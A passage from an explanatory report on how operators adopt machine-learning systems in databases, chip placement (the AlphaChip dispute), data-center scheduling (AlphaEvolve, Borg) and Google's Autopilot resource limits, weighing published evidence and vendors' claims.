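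w<sub>q</sub> cost(q, C′) ≤ (1 + λ) w<sub>q</sub> cost(q, C) for every query q

C is the old set of indexes, C′ is the new one, and w<sub>q</sub> is the query's weight, which may reflect how often it runs. With λ = 0.05, for example, a query that cost 100 units before could cost at most 105 afterward, however much the others improved. AIM also explains each recommendation and includes supporting measurements so engineers can check it.

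| System | Where it tests a new index | What it does about a slower query |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SQL Database | On the live database, in normal use | Removes the index if performance suffers |
| Oracle | On the live database, hidden from normal queries | Keeps the index but returns that query to its old plan |
| Meta's AIM | On a copy | Tries to catch the problem before the index reaches production |

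Chakkappen and colleagues argue against testing on a copy because a large database is expensive to duplicate and hard to keep synchronized. Engineers also tend to replay only a core set of queries on the copy. If they leave out the writes, the test won't show the write overhead that caused Virtual-DBA's revert. A copy probably makes more sense for Meta, which owns its databases and can decide whether the extra machines are worth the money.

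AIM and Oracle's software propose indexes mainly by analyzing which columns the queries use, not by training a model. Their spread is therefore evidence that operators will accept automatic changes to a production database, but much weaker evidence that they will accept changes chosen by a trained model. Microsoft describes its service as using AI and machine learning, but there too the final decision depends on measurements, which would work just as well for an index that a person proposed.

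### OtterTune from laboratory to bank

Machine learning was more central to OtterTune. In *A Demonstration of the OtterTune Automatic Database Management System Tuning Service*, Zhang, Van Aken and colleagues (2018) describe the version they built at Carnegie Mellon. It observed a database for five minutes, recommended new knob settings, installed them, restarted the database if the user allowed it to make changes, and repeated the cycle until the user was satisfied. To choose settings, it found the most similar workload it had tuned before, fitted a statistical model to data from both workloads, and predicted how other settings would perform. It picked some settings because they were likely to perform well and others to gather data that would improve the model.

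In laboratory tests, OtterTune's settings cut response times by 58 to 94% compared with the default settings or those from other tuning tools. Within an hour, OtterTune also found settings that performed nearly as well as those chosen by expert administrators.

The team chose to tune knobs rather than indexes partly for privacy. Pavlo told IBM that earlier tools for choosing indexes needed access to a customer's data and queries, whereas a knob tuner might need only performance counters. This made the product easier for an outside company to offer. A cloud provider already runs the database, so it has much less need to avoid tools that require that access.

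OtterTune's most important field test lasted ten months at the French bank Société Générale, and Van Aken and colleagues published the results in 2021. According to Pavlo, OtterTune improved performance by up to 50% on an Oracle database that experts had already tuned. Expert tuning is a demanding baseline, but 50% was the best result, and the account comes from people who were starting a company to sell the product.

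They had decided to form the company in February 2020. *Let's do this!* (Pavlo and Van Aken, 2021) announced its first commercial release and an investment from the venture capital firm Accel. Datamation's *Database-Tuning Platform OtterTune Launches* reported that the company listed Booking.com as another early user and charged a small setup fee plus a monthly price for each database. OtterTune (2022) announced another $12 million from investors. The company shut down the service and let all its staff go on June 14, 2024, according to *Ottertune Is Dead!* (Jamison, 2024).

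### Why did OtterTune's customers leave?

Co-founder Bohan Zhang discussed the company's problems at PostgresConf in November 2024. In his slides for the talk, *Lessons Learned from Automatically Optimizing Databases Using Machine Learning*, he says that automated tuning with machine learning works better in the real world than in the laboratory, and that three quite different types of model performed about equally well. He does not describe the technology as a failure.

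The team did face technical obstacles, however. It had hoped to experiment on test databases, but customers' test databases usually ran on smaller machines with only part of the data. Most customers also could not record and replay their real traffic. Live traffic kept changing, so it was hard to tell whether new settings had helped. Measuring the effect of an index is easier for Azure's indexing service because it can compare the particular queries that the index affects, while a setting may affect all queries at once.

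Most customers nevertheless let OtterTune tune their production databases, as long as they could control the process. They wanted to set limits for each knob, choose when tuning could run, schedule restarts, and approve changes. They also wanted explanations, which the learned models did not provide, so Zhang recommends combining such models with rules based on expert knowledge.

Restarts show why people wanted to stay involved. Pavlo told IBM that an algorithm cannot easily work out whether a business can tolerate having its database offline, because the consequences fall outside the database. A bank might accept a two-minute restart on Sunday night but not on Monday morning, even for the same improvement.

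Zhang gives the commercial problems more weight. He calls database tuning "more of a vitamin than a painkiller", something customers liked but could postpone. Many got most of the benefit during the free first month and then left. The company had hoped that changing workloads would give customers a reason to keep paying, but they did not do so often enough.

Large customers would not pay much either. A company with 1,000 databases might employ five engineers to manage them, and Zhang suggests it might still need only five for 2,000. Even a large company would pay only about one administrator's salary, roughly $150,000 a year. At that price, OtterTune would have needed 80 large customers for its yearly revenue to equal the $12 million it had raised in 2022.

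These problems explain why the company was vulnerable, but not why it closed when it did. They are not evidence that customers had rejected machine learning, since those who left after a free month may have been satisfied with their new settings.

By then OtterTune also tuned indexes and queries, so the difference between knobs and indexes cannot fully explain why it closed while Azure's service survived. Microsoft includes index tuning in the price of the database, so customers do not have to find another supplier, give it access, or persuade a manager to approve the expense. Microsoft can also spread the development cost over millions of databases, and a customer who gets most of the benefit in the first month keeps renting the database.

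## Why did Google keep using its chip-placement system while outsiders disputed it?

Google's chip designers can measure a layout from AlphaChip, the company's learned placement system, before anyone manufactures the chip. According to its developers, AlphaChip's layouts often beat the alternatives on Google's own designs. Researchers who tried the system on public designs mostly found that older methods did as well or better with far less computing time. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different designs, and Google's chip teams only need good layouts for their own chips.

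### Placing blocks one at a time

One section of a modern chip may contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and millions of small circuits called standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Other software then places the standard cells and routes the wires. If two macros that exchange a lot of data are far apart, the long wires between them make the chip use more power or run more slowly.

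Engineers have long placed macros by hand or with hand-written algorithms. One of these, simulated annealing, dates from the 1980s. It starts with a rough layout and repeatedly swaps and shifts macros at random. It accepts some changes that make the layout worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre result.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an RL policy to do the job instead. They reported in the journal *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers on every key measure. The method has four steps:

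1. Software divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. The policy places the macros one after another, each at the center of a grid cell.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a quick approximate method positions the clusters.
4. The software calculates a cost for the whole layout, and the policy's reward is the negative of that cost.

The policy can start from scratch on each new design, or it can first train on other designs, which is called pre-training. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) explains that AlphaChip first trains on memory controllers, network blocks and other blocks from earlier generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip.

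### Why a better score can mean a worse chip

The cost in step 4 is a quick stand-in for the quality of the finished chip. With the weights used in the main outside tests, it is

W + 0.5 D + 0.5 C

where W is an estimate of wire length, D measures how tightly the components are packed, and C measures how many wires compete for the same space. Lower is better. Google's public code gives D a weight of 1 by default, but Google engineers advised the testers to use 0.5. Nothing in the formula measures timing, that is, whether signals arrive when the chip needs them.

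The most thorough outside test is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego. They first posted their results in 2023 and later repeated the work with many changes for a journal, which accepted it in December 2025. One of their designs was a four-core processor called BlackParrot. On the formula used as a stand-in for layout quality, where lower is better, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.970 and a human expert's scored 1.263. But when commercial software completed both layouts, the expert's needed 22% less wire, and its late signals added up to 322 nanoseconds of delay, compared with 1,486 for AlphaChip's. The formula had penalized the expert's layout for crowding that the routing software was able to handle.

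To see whether this was typical, the UCSD team took 30 layouts of a smaller processor, Ariane, that had low cost scores, and compared their ranking by cost with their ranking by wire length and worst timing violation in the finished design. The rank correlation τ was 0.40 for wire length and 0.05 for the timing violation. If there are no ties, the cost puts a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the right order, which is 70% for wire length and about 53% for timing, barely better than chance.

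Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected to an earlier version of this test. They argued that the correlations were mostly positive, that machine learning often relies on weak stand-ins, and that the UCSD team had left out layouts that scored poorly. The last objection has some merit, because any correlation weakens when the items compared are all similar. But a placement program has to choose among good layouts at the end of its search, so its performance in that range matters most.

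Standard design tools can complete any proposed layout and report its power, timing and rule violations, so an engineer does not have to trust the stand-in. If a layout is bad, the team can discard it and lose only some computing time. Few of the operators in the earlier cases could examine a decision this thoroughly before it took effect.

### Google's evidence from its own chips

In May 2020, AlphaChip's developers ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks, according to a reply to critics by Goldie and colleagues. The engineer responsible for each block used only measurements of final quality to rank anonymous layouts by AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial programs. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with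 4 ties.

If AlphaChip and the first program had been equally good, 13 or more wins in 17 decided contests would have happened by chance only about one time in 40, so the difference on those blocks is probably real. But the result comes from the system's developers, who published it four years later without figures for individual blocks. They did not name the commercial programs, saying that the vendors' licenses forbid public comparisons. Nobody outside Google can check whether the programs had good settings.

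Google then put AlphaChip's layouts into chips that it sent for manufacture.

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | March 2024 | 7 |

Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip placed a larger share of the blocks in each new TPU generation and beat human experts by a growing margin. They say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, "even after AlphaChip was outperforming human experts on the metrics". They consider this reasonable because the team has to deliver reliable chips and must avoid unnecessary risks.

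### What the critics tested

A second team at Google made the first serious challenge. It compared the method with simulated annealing on 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public circuits from IBM, using a version of annealing with more kinds of moves than the one in the *Nature* paper. Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that annealing usually produced better layouts in less time, and that pre-training made little difference.

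Google did not allow the critics to publish their study. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the experiments did not support the study's conclusions, and the AlphaChip developers gave the committee short scripts that produced much better RL results than the critics had reported. They also say that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and did not disclose this in his article. Outsiders cannot settle which team ran the method properly because the TPU blocks are secret.

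The IBM circuits are public, but the two sides disagree about their relevance. Markov argues that wire length is a fair test at any scale, because halving every distance also halves every layout's wire length and leaves the ranking unchanged. Goldie and colleagues reply to a similar criticism that wires become congested more easily on modern chips, so the weights in the cost formula may need adjusting for older ones. Markov is right about wire length alone, but a layout must also leave enough room to route the wires.

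The UCSD team's 2023 study tested the RL method on three public processor designs, using versions for older manufacturing processes. Annealing, human designers and a commercial chip-design program from Cadence generally beat the RL method. Goldie and colleagues raised several objections, and the team changed its later tests to address them.

| Objection to the 2023 tests | What the UCSD team did later | What it found |
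|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the model Google released in 2024, which Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | Pre-training rescued the largest design, on which training from scratch failed |
| 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Used 256 collectors and the same 8 processors, citing Google's own advice that this setup was adequate | On Google's public version of Ariane, the cost was lower than in Google's published run |
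| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training length and repeated failed runs | Identical runs could still succeed once and fail the next time |
| Old manufacturing processes | Added versions for a modern 7-nanometer process | Annealing gave shorter wiring on all three designs |

The team now had nine cases, three designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of them. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in six, but their table supports only five. Cadence's program had the shortest wiring of any method in eight cases, but AlphaChip had smaller timing violations than Cadence's in three. AlphaChip therefore had some value on these designs, but it was rarely the best choice.

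The methods differed much more in how much computing they used. On one version of BlackParrot, AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on a cluster, while annealing took 11 hours on one server and Cadence's program took 20 minutes. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours, and its layout still scored slightly better. This second test is relevant because Google had said that it used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

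Goldie and colleagues had also objected to the use of Cadence's program, which they said came out after their method and might have built on it. The UCSD team therefore ran three versions of the program, including one from 2019. On the 7-nanometer Ariane, the 2019 version needed 13% less wire than AlphaChip. This result is hard to reconcile with Google's blind study, in which AlphaChip clearly beat commercial programs. The two studies tested different blocks and may also have used different programs and settings.

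The later tests have limits. The UCSD team tested the method in the *Nature* paper rather than Google's current system, so it left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the small cells. Google's pre-trained model had also learned from TPU blocks, so testing it on public processor designs may have put it at a disadvantage, which would be another case of distribution shift. However, the team's own models did worse than Google's even though they were pre-trained on variants of the test designs, so similarity between training and test designs is not all that matters.

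### Criticisms that lost force, and data that stayed secret

One of the more damaging charges was that the *Nature* paper had left out a step. Before running the method, Google's team used rough positions from commercial software to help group the small cells. Critics suspected that the RL policy owed part of its success to these positions, and the UCSD team's 2023 tests found that the step shortened the wiring by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied with a test on a TPU block, which found that removing the step made almost no difference. When the UCSD team repeated its experiment with newer code and longer training, it no longer found a benefit.

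The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because Google has published its RL code and a pre-trained model but not the TPU blocks or the training data. It released two parts of the software only as compiled programs, which the UCSD team had to reconstruct to see how they worked. Markov adds that without the training data, nobody can rule out that the model had already been trained on designs like those in its tests. Goldie and colleagues deny that it was, and say that modern chip designs are too commercially sensitive to publish. They also complained that the UCSD team had refused more than ten requests for files needed to repeat some of its 2023 results. The team has since put the code and data for its later study online.

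Google could still run AlphaChip on public designs and publish the results. *Updates Spark Uproar* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that the magazine asked Google for such benchmarks and did not receive them. Because Google had supplied none, Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, used the UCSD team's results. He told the magazine that on 18 designs Google's method needed on average 35% more wire than RePlAce, a free academic program.

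Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Markov (2023) says in *The False Dawn* that Kahng also reviewed that paper for the journal and once supervised Markov's doctorate. The preprint lists Markov's employer as Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. These ties are a reason to give more weight to tests that others can repeat than to anyone's summary of them.

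As of November 2025, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results, according to the UCSD team. Goldie and colleagues say another Google team reproduced them before the company released the code, but that team had access to material that outsiders lack.

### Why might Google use a method that loses public tests?

Markov suggests that Google was "dogfooding", or using its own product even if it was inferior. Most chips have some blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, where a slightly worse layout would do no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this explanation absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, far more valuable to Google than a research paper. The growth from 10 layouts to 25 over three generations also counts against the chip team merely doing its colleagues a favor. But Google has not said which blocks AlphaChip placed, so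 Markov's explanation could be true of some of them.

A more charitable explanation is that a design team can try several methods on each block and keep the best result. Even if AlphaChip is worse on average and beats the existing layout on only 25 of 100 blocks, the team still gains 25 better layouts. Google's blind study suggests a higher success rate, but confirming it would require knowing how many layouts were tried as well as how many were used.

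Computing costs are also less of an obstacle for Google than for academic researchers. Cheng and colleagues estimate that renting the equipment for AlphaChip costs about $33 an hour, so the 64-hour run on BlackParrot would cost roughly $2,100, excluding pre-training, compared with $36 for annealing. A university laboratory would notice the difference on every experiment, but a company spending billions on a chip can easily justify $2,100 for even a slightly better layout.

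Google also has years of earlier TPU designs to train on, which a company designing its first chip would not have. Markov concedes that pre-training on earlier versions of almost the same design gave small improvements, and that Google may be using RL this way when it revises a chip. He considers this use valid but says the *Nature* paper did not describe it.

None of this answers the strongest objection, which is that Google could have obtained good layouts with fewer resources by improving its annealing software or using Cadence's program. The public tests suggest that it could. But the TPU team could measure the particular layouts it was considering and decide whether to accept them without knowing whether RL was the best way to produce them.

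### The journal's review and the lawsuit

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims, and began a second peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum left every major concern unanswered. A commentary that had introduced the paper in *Nature* was retracted by its author. The paper stands, but the journal's decision does not show that AlphaChip beats other methods on designs the reviewers did not test.

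Satrajit Chatterjee, a manager at Google who worked on the internal study, brought the lawsuit after the company fired him in 2022. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) presents him as a whistleblower. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss his claims. According to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), the judge found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. At that stage a judge decides whether a case may proceed, not whether the allegations are true. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had admitted he had no evidence of fraud. No court appears to have ruled publicly on the fraud allegations.

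### What other chip designers use

MediaTek, a large Taiwanese chip designer, is the best-known outside user of AlphaChip. Google DeepMind reports that MediaTek extended the system to speed up development of its most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area. In the same article, MediaTek says it combined the technique with "the industry's best practices". This is evidence that another company found the idea useful, but neither company gives figures, and the improvements may be due as much to MediaTek's additions as to AlphaChip.

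Researchers now treat AlphaChip more as a starting point than as the method to beat. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits it as the first to treat macro placement as an RL problem but criticizes how much trial and error it needs. It needs so much partly because the policy gets no feedback on the layout's quality until it has placed every macro. *See it to Place it* (2026), which guides placement with a model that interprets images, keeps the *Nature* paper's practice of fixing the macros before placing the small cells, but its learned baseline is a later system, ChiPFormer.

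Learned placement in general has a mixed record. Markov cites a 2024 study in which Chinese researchers compared seven methods on 20 circuits. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and other conventional optimizers. The researchers left out AlphaChip because they could not reproduce it.

Most chip companies buy their design software, mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Cadence has included the placement program from the UCSD tests in its layout software since 2019, so its customers, like users of Azure's index tuning, can try it without adopting anything new. The UCSD results are a good reason to use the program, but they are not evidence for machine learning, because Cadence keeps the code secret and Cheng and colleagues do not describe the program as a learned system.

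Cadence and Synopsys also sell tools that they advertise as using AI. Goldie and colleagues count one of these, Synopsys's DSO.ai, among the work that AlphaChip inspired. In the article they cite for it, Synopsys and Amazon's cloud business promise lower power and faster delivery, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. License terms have long discouraged customers from publishing comparisons, though Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed their rules for researchers since 2022, which allowed the UCSD team to publish its scripts. Vendors are still the main source of information on how many companies use these tools and how much they gain.

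The vendors have since turned to AI agents. In February 2026, Cadence announced an agent for designing and checking chips, and Siemens announced agents for its own design and checking software (both cited in *Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026). These announcements show that companies can buy such agents, but not whether any have adopted them.

OpenAI also used AI on its own chip. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that AI-assisted design halved the typical development time for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. The figure covers the whole project, so it does not show how much of the time saved came from placement. Like Google, OpenAI supplied the AI and owned the chip, so it could try the tools without persuading an outside customer.

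## Do operators accept AI-written code more readily than a model that decides live?

Google has accepted both AI-written code and a model that decides live. Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in its data centers, uses an AI-written rule to help place jobs and a learned model to help place customers' virtual machines. The rule's developers prefer readable code to a neural policy, but Google put the model into service too, limiting it to a narrow choice.

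### Five costs of running a model live

Tan argues that machine learning has stayed a collection of separate projects in computer systems because a model that runs live is expensive to own. He gives five reasons:

- Computing overhead: a cache decides what to drop in nanoseconds, and even a small neural network often takes longer to run than the operation it is supposed to improve.
- Distribution shift: workloads change, so someone has to notice the change, retrain the model, test it again and release it.
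- Tail behavior: rare events are scarce in the training data, and training for a good average can sacrifice them for a small gain in common cases.
- Maintenance: a 50-line rule becomes a pipeline for collecting data, training, tracking versions and monitoring. Engineers also cannot read a neural network to find out why it made a bad choice.
- Scarce expertise: the team has to understand both machine learning and the system, especially when it defines what counts as a good decision.

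NVIDIA and Facebook had earlier avoided some of these problems by training a neural network and then replacing it with something simpler. NVIDIA used decision trees, and Facebook used a three-number video rule. Tan expects AI agents to make the network unnecessary. The agent writes the code during development, and the live system runs only that code. In Tan's view, this removes the five barriers "at a stroke".

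### The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Engineers give it a working program and an automatic way to score new versions. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, and the agent builds on the versions that score well.

Google's engineers used an early version on a problem in Borg. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so that processor capacity is stranded. Starting from the rule then in production, AlphaEvolve arrived at this score for each machine with room for the job:

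score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by the capacity free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. The terms c and m favor machines with plenty of room. The two fractions add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favor machines on which the job would use the same share of the free processor capacity and the free memory.

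Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. The rule picks the first machine, which makes sense because the job would leave the second with one core and 48 gigabytes, a combination few jobs could use.

A much emptier machine, with 40 cores and 160 gigabytes free, scores −2.2, so the formula by itself would choose it over either of the others. An engineer can see this preference in the formula before release and check whether it conflicts with keeping machines free for large jobs. With a neural policy, the engineer would have to discover the preference by testing.

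The engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's data centers. They then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The published account gives no comparison group or margin of error for this figure.

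A bad score, like a wrong forecast in the virtual-machine scheduler, can waste capacity but cannot put a job on a machine where it does not fit.

AlphaEvolve's developers say they chose its code over deep RL because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no results for the RL alternative, and they were presenting their own product. If the code did perform better, Google had a good reason to choose it regardless of readability, so the case is weak evidence of how much readability mattered. Facebook's choice is better evidence because its engineers accepted slightly worse simulated performance to get a rule they could read.

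### Which AI-written code has reached production?

Google has reported several other uses of the agent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the agent a core component of Google's infrastructure, but does not always make clear whether a particular result went into service.

| What the AI wrote | Reported result | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, cutting total training time by 1% | In production |
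| A change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Added to the design of a coming chip, though standard design tools found the same saving |
| Changes to low-level code for running a language model | Main part 32% faster | Experts confirmed that it was correct, but Google reported no deployment |
| Rules for merging stored data in Spanner, a Google database | 20% less data written to storage per request | Google says it improved Spanner, but gives no details of a roll-out |
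| Rules for what to drop from a cache | Found in two days instead of months | No deployment reported |
| Routes for collecting orders in an FM Logistic warehouse | 10.4% more efficient | In production in Poland |
| ReForge's rules for choosing video quality | Beat RobustMPC and Pensieve | Tested on recorded connections only |

The rule for training Gemini was fairly safe to try, because it affects how fast the multiplication runs but not the answer. It also replaced several months of engineers' work with days of automated experiments.

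Almost all this evidence comes from Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. In most of the production cases, Google owned the system the code went into. The warehouse case is an exception, and Google Cloud reports that it began as a pilot. Tan cites academic projects in which agents found scheduling and load-balancing algorithms that beat experts' designs, but describes that work as offline research in which a person starts each run.

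### What AI-written code does not avoid

Tan's strongest point is about computing overhead. Borg can calculate AlphaEvolve's score with a few divisions and additions, and any neural network would probably need more computation.

The claim about distribution shift is weaker. An agent can rewrite code when the workload changes, but someone has to notice that the old code no longer works well. Tan concedes that detecting this is hard and little studied, and names no production system that does it automatically. AlphaEvolve's rule is a fixed formula that did well on snapshots of Google's workloads. It may work less well on another company's workloads, or on Google's own in a few years.

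Alibaba Cloud has measured how quickly fixed rules can become outdated. *DVLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined other companies' schedulers, which place virtual machines by sorting their predicted lifetimes into fixed categories, such as under 1 hour, 1 to 10 hours, and 10 to 100 hours. It counted the categories as useful in a cluster only if no single category contained 95% or more of the virtual machines. Among clusters where the categories of two Google schedulers were useful at first, the share that still met this test fell within 60 days to 55% for one scheduler and 44% for the other.

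Engineers had chosen those boundaries by hand, so retraining the model would not have updated them. But the test is harsh, because a scheduler that put every virtual machine lasting less than a day in one category could still be useful by identifying the few machines that last for months. At Alibaba, the short-lived machines make up 96% of requests but use under 2% of processor time.

AI-written code can also fit its test too closely. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 equally good rules, and the simulator's score for each has a typical random error of 0.2 percentage points. The best score will be about 0.65 points too high by luck. That is nearly as large as the gain Google reported, so it mattered that Google tested the winning rule on new data. But new data does not reveal every rare failure. One control rule that a language model wrote passed every safety check and still stalled on unfamiliar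 targets.

People also have to review the code. A one-line formula is easy to review, but AlphaEvolve's improvement to a program that searches for matrix-multiplication methods is harder because it took 15 rounds of changes to several components. Tschand and colleagues find the same difficulty throughout computer engineering, where AI now produces candidates quickly but testing them remains slow, expensive or incomplete.

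Engineers still need expertise when AI writes the code. Tan says it matters most in deciding which workloads count and what the right decision is, and engineers have to build those judgments into the scoring program. Google already had a data-center simulator and records to run through it, which many companies lack.

Tan accounts for most of this by requiring verification and a fallback, and calls self-rewriting without verification "an incident generator". AI-written code lets engineers deal with more of the five costs before release, when a mistake wastes computing time instead of causing an outage. But it does not remove those costs as completely as the phrase "at a stroke" suggests.

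### Learned models that do run live

Engineers can reduce the same overhead for a model, as Google did with its virtual-machine scheduler. Ling and colleagues compiled the model into Borg instead of running it on separate servers. A typical prediction takes 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than in an earlier Microsoft system that used separate servers. The additional load on Borg is generally too small to measure. Google also tests and releases the model with the scheduler, so the model needs no separate release process.

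The model has little effect on which server is chosen. Borg compares suitable servers on a series of criteria in a fixed order, and moves to the next criterion only to break a tie. Predicted lifetime comes near the end, after more important goals such as spreading work so that one fault cannot stop all of it. The scheduler estimates how much longer the new virtual machine would keep each server occupied and rounds the estimate into steps, so that 65 and 85 minutes count as equal.

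Ling and colleagues also designed a version that gives lifetimes a larger role and can make choices the old scheduler could not. In simulation it increased the share of empty servers by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the tie-breaker, so the more cautious design apparently gave up little. All the production results they report are for the tie-breaker. They write that Microsoft's team similarly passed over its best algorithm, which did badly when predictions were wrong, and deployed one that saved less but tolerated errors better.

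Alibaba also uses lifetime predictions in production. Zhang and colleagues report that their scheduler fills machines 0.6 percentage points more densely than earlier methods. It adjusts its categories as workloads change, and a slower process later moves some of the misplaced long-lived virtual machines. But 40% of Alibaba's virtual machines cannot be moved, because of their hardware, workload or company policy, so a bad placement of one of these cannot be corrected this way.

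Caches leave much less time for a prediction, and their existing rules are good. Google's *Preference learning with automated feedback for cache eviction* (2023) says that engineers have refined these rules for decades and that learned policies struggle to beat them reliably outside benchmarks. In *HALP*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a learned policy for the caches that deliver YouTube videos. They list three obstacles to deployment: the computation required, the need to improve the average without making any location worse, and the difficulty of measuring the effect in noisy live traffic.

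HALP (Heuristic Aided Learned Preference), which Tan counts as deployed, keeps a hand-written rule and adds a model to it. Such a combination needs less computation, as *Machine Learning Over Heuristic* (Yang, Berger and colleagues, 2023) explains. Most learned caches need many predictions to choose one item to drop. In the paper's design, an ordinary rule first narrows the choice to likely candidates, and the model examines only those.

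Two other systems on Tan's list are weaker evidence. One is LLAMA, a memory allocator that predicts how long a program will need each piece of data and stores pieces with similar lifetimes together. If a block of memory stays in use longer than expected, LLAMA reclassifies it as longer-lived. Ling and colleagues borrowed this idea of correcting predictions and used it in their scheduler. Two of them also helped design LLAMA, but they do not mention it running in production.

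The other, Catur, is an RL system that decides which processors and memory inside a server each virtual machine should use. Placing a virtual machine's memory far from its processors can slow some programs by more than 30%. In *Virtual Machine NUMA Placement at Scale*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues replayed records of 100 million virtual machines from a large cloud provider. Their best RL model performed better on average than the hand-written rules but caused serious slowdowns 44% more often than the best of those rules. This is the tail problem that Tan, a co-author of the paper, describes.

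The team limited the damage in two ways. The policy chooses among four simple placement rules instead of picking a location directly, so even a poor choice follows a sensible rule. Before each placement, the software also simulates which requests might come next and avoids actions that would probably cause a serious slowdown. With both measures, Catur reduced the average defect by 34% compared with the best existing policy. Zhao and colleagues say only that the provider has deployed it for "early trials".

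### How Autopilot won its users' trust

Google's Autopilot needed acceptance from thousands of engineers rather than one infrastructure team. It sets each job's processor and memory limits. Borg may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, so people who set limits by hand usually ask for far more than they need. Google charges teams for what they reserve, but *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the charges had only a limited effect.

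Autopilot offers a simple method, which bases the limit on statistics of recent use, and a learned one. The learned method contains many small models. Each looks for the limit L with the lowest value of

w<sub>o</sub> o(L) + w<sub>u</sub> u(L) + w<sub>Δ</sub> Δ(L)

where o(L) reflects how often use exceeded L, u(L) reflects how often it stayed below, and Δ(L) is 1 if L would change the current limit and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the importance of each. The models differ in how quickly they discount old data and how much safety margin they add. For each job, Autopilot uses the model that would have worked best so far.

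Setting memory limits is easier to learn than cooling or video delivery. Unless a job ran out of memory, Autopilot can use the job's memory usage to calculate how well nearly any other limit would have worked, without having to try it. The limits also had to make sense to the job's owner, and small models make them easier to explain.

Google's engineers introduced new versions of Autopilot's methods in stages. They began with simulations on past data, then ran each method in production without acting on its recommendations. In both stages they looked closely at the jobs with the worst results as well as the averages. They then ran live randomized tests on a small fraction of users, and finally released the method to one cluster at a time, with hours between clusters.

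Before using Autopilot, job owners could see on Google's standard dashboard what limits it would have set, even for jobs still managed by hand. In one example, a new release of a program leaked memory and its tasks began to crash at about 5:30 p.m. The engineer on call did not manage to raise the memory limit until 7:30. The dashboard showed that Autopilot would have raised it automatically, probably preventing the crashes while engineers looked for the leak.

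Google then turned Autopilot on by default for new jobs and for existing jobs that used up to about ten machines' worth of resources. It gave people notice and let them opt out, and almost nobody objected. Owners of large jobs had to agree first. Some of them had spent years refining their own scaling rules, so Google let them keep those rules and have Autopilot carry them out. Within three months, such custom rules were managing 13% of the fleet's resources. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource use.

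Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard memory limit, but kills one that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more, because they ran out of memory.

| How the limit was set | Average share of reserved memory unused | Days with serious crashes |
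|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple method | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, learned method | 23% | 98 |

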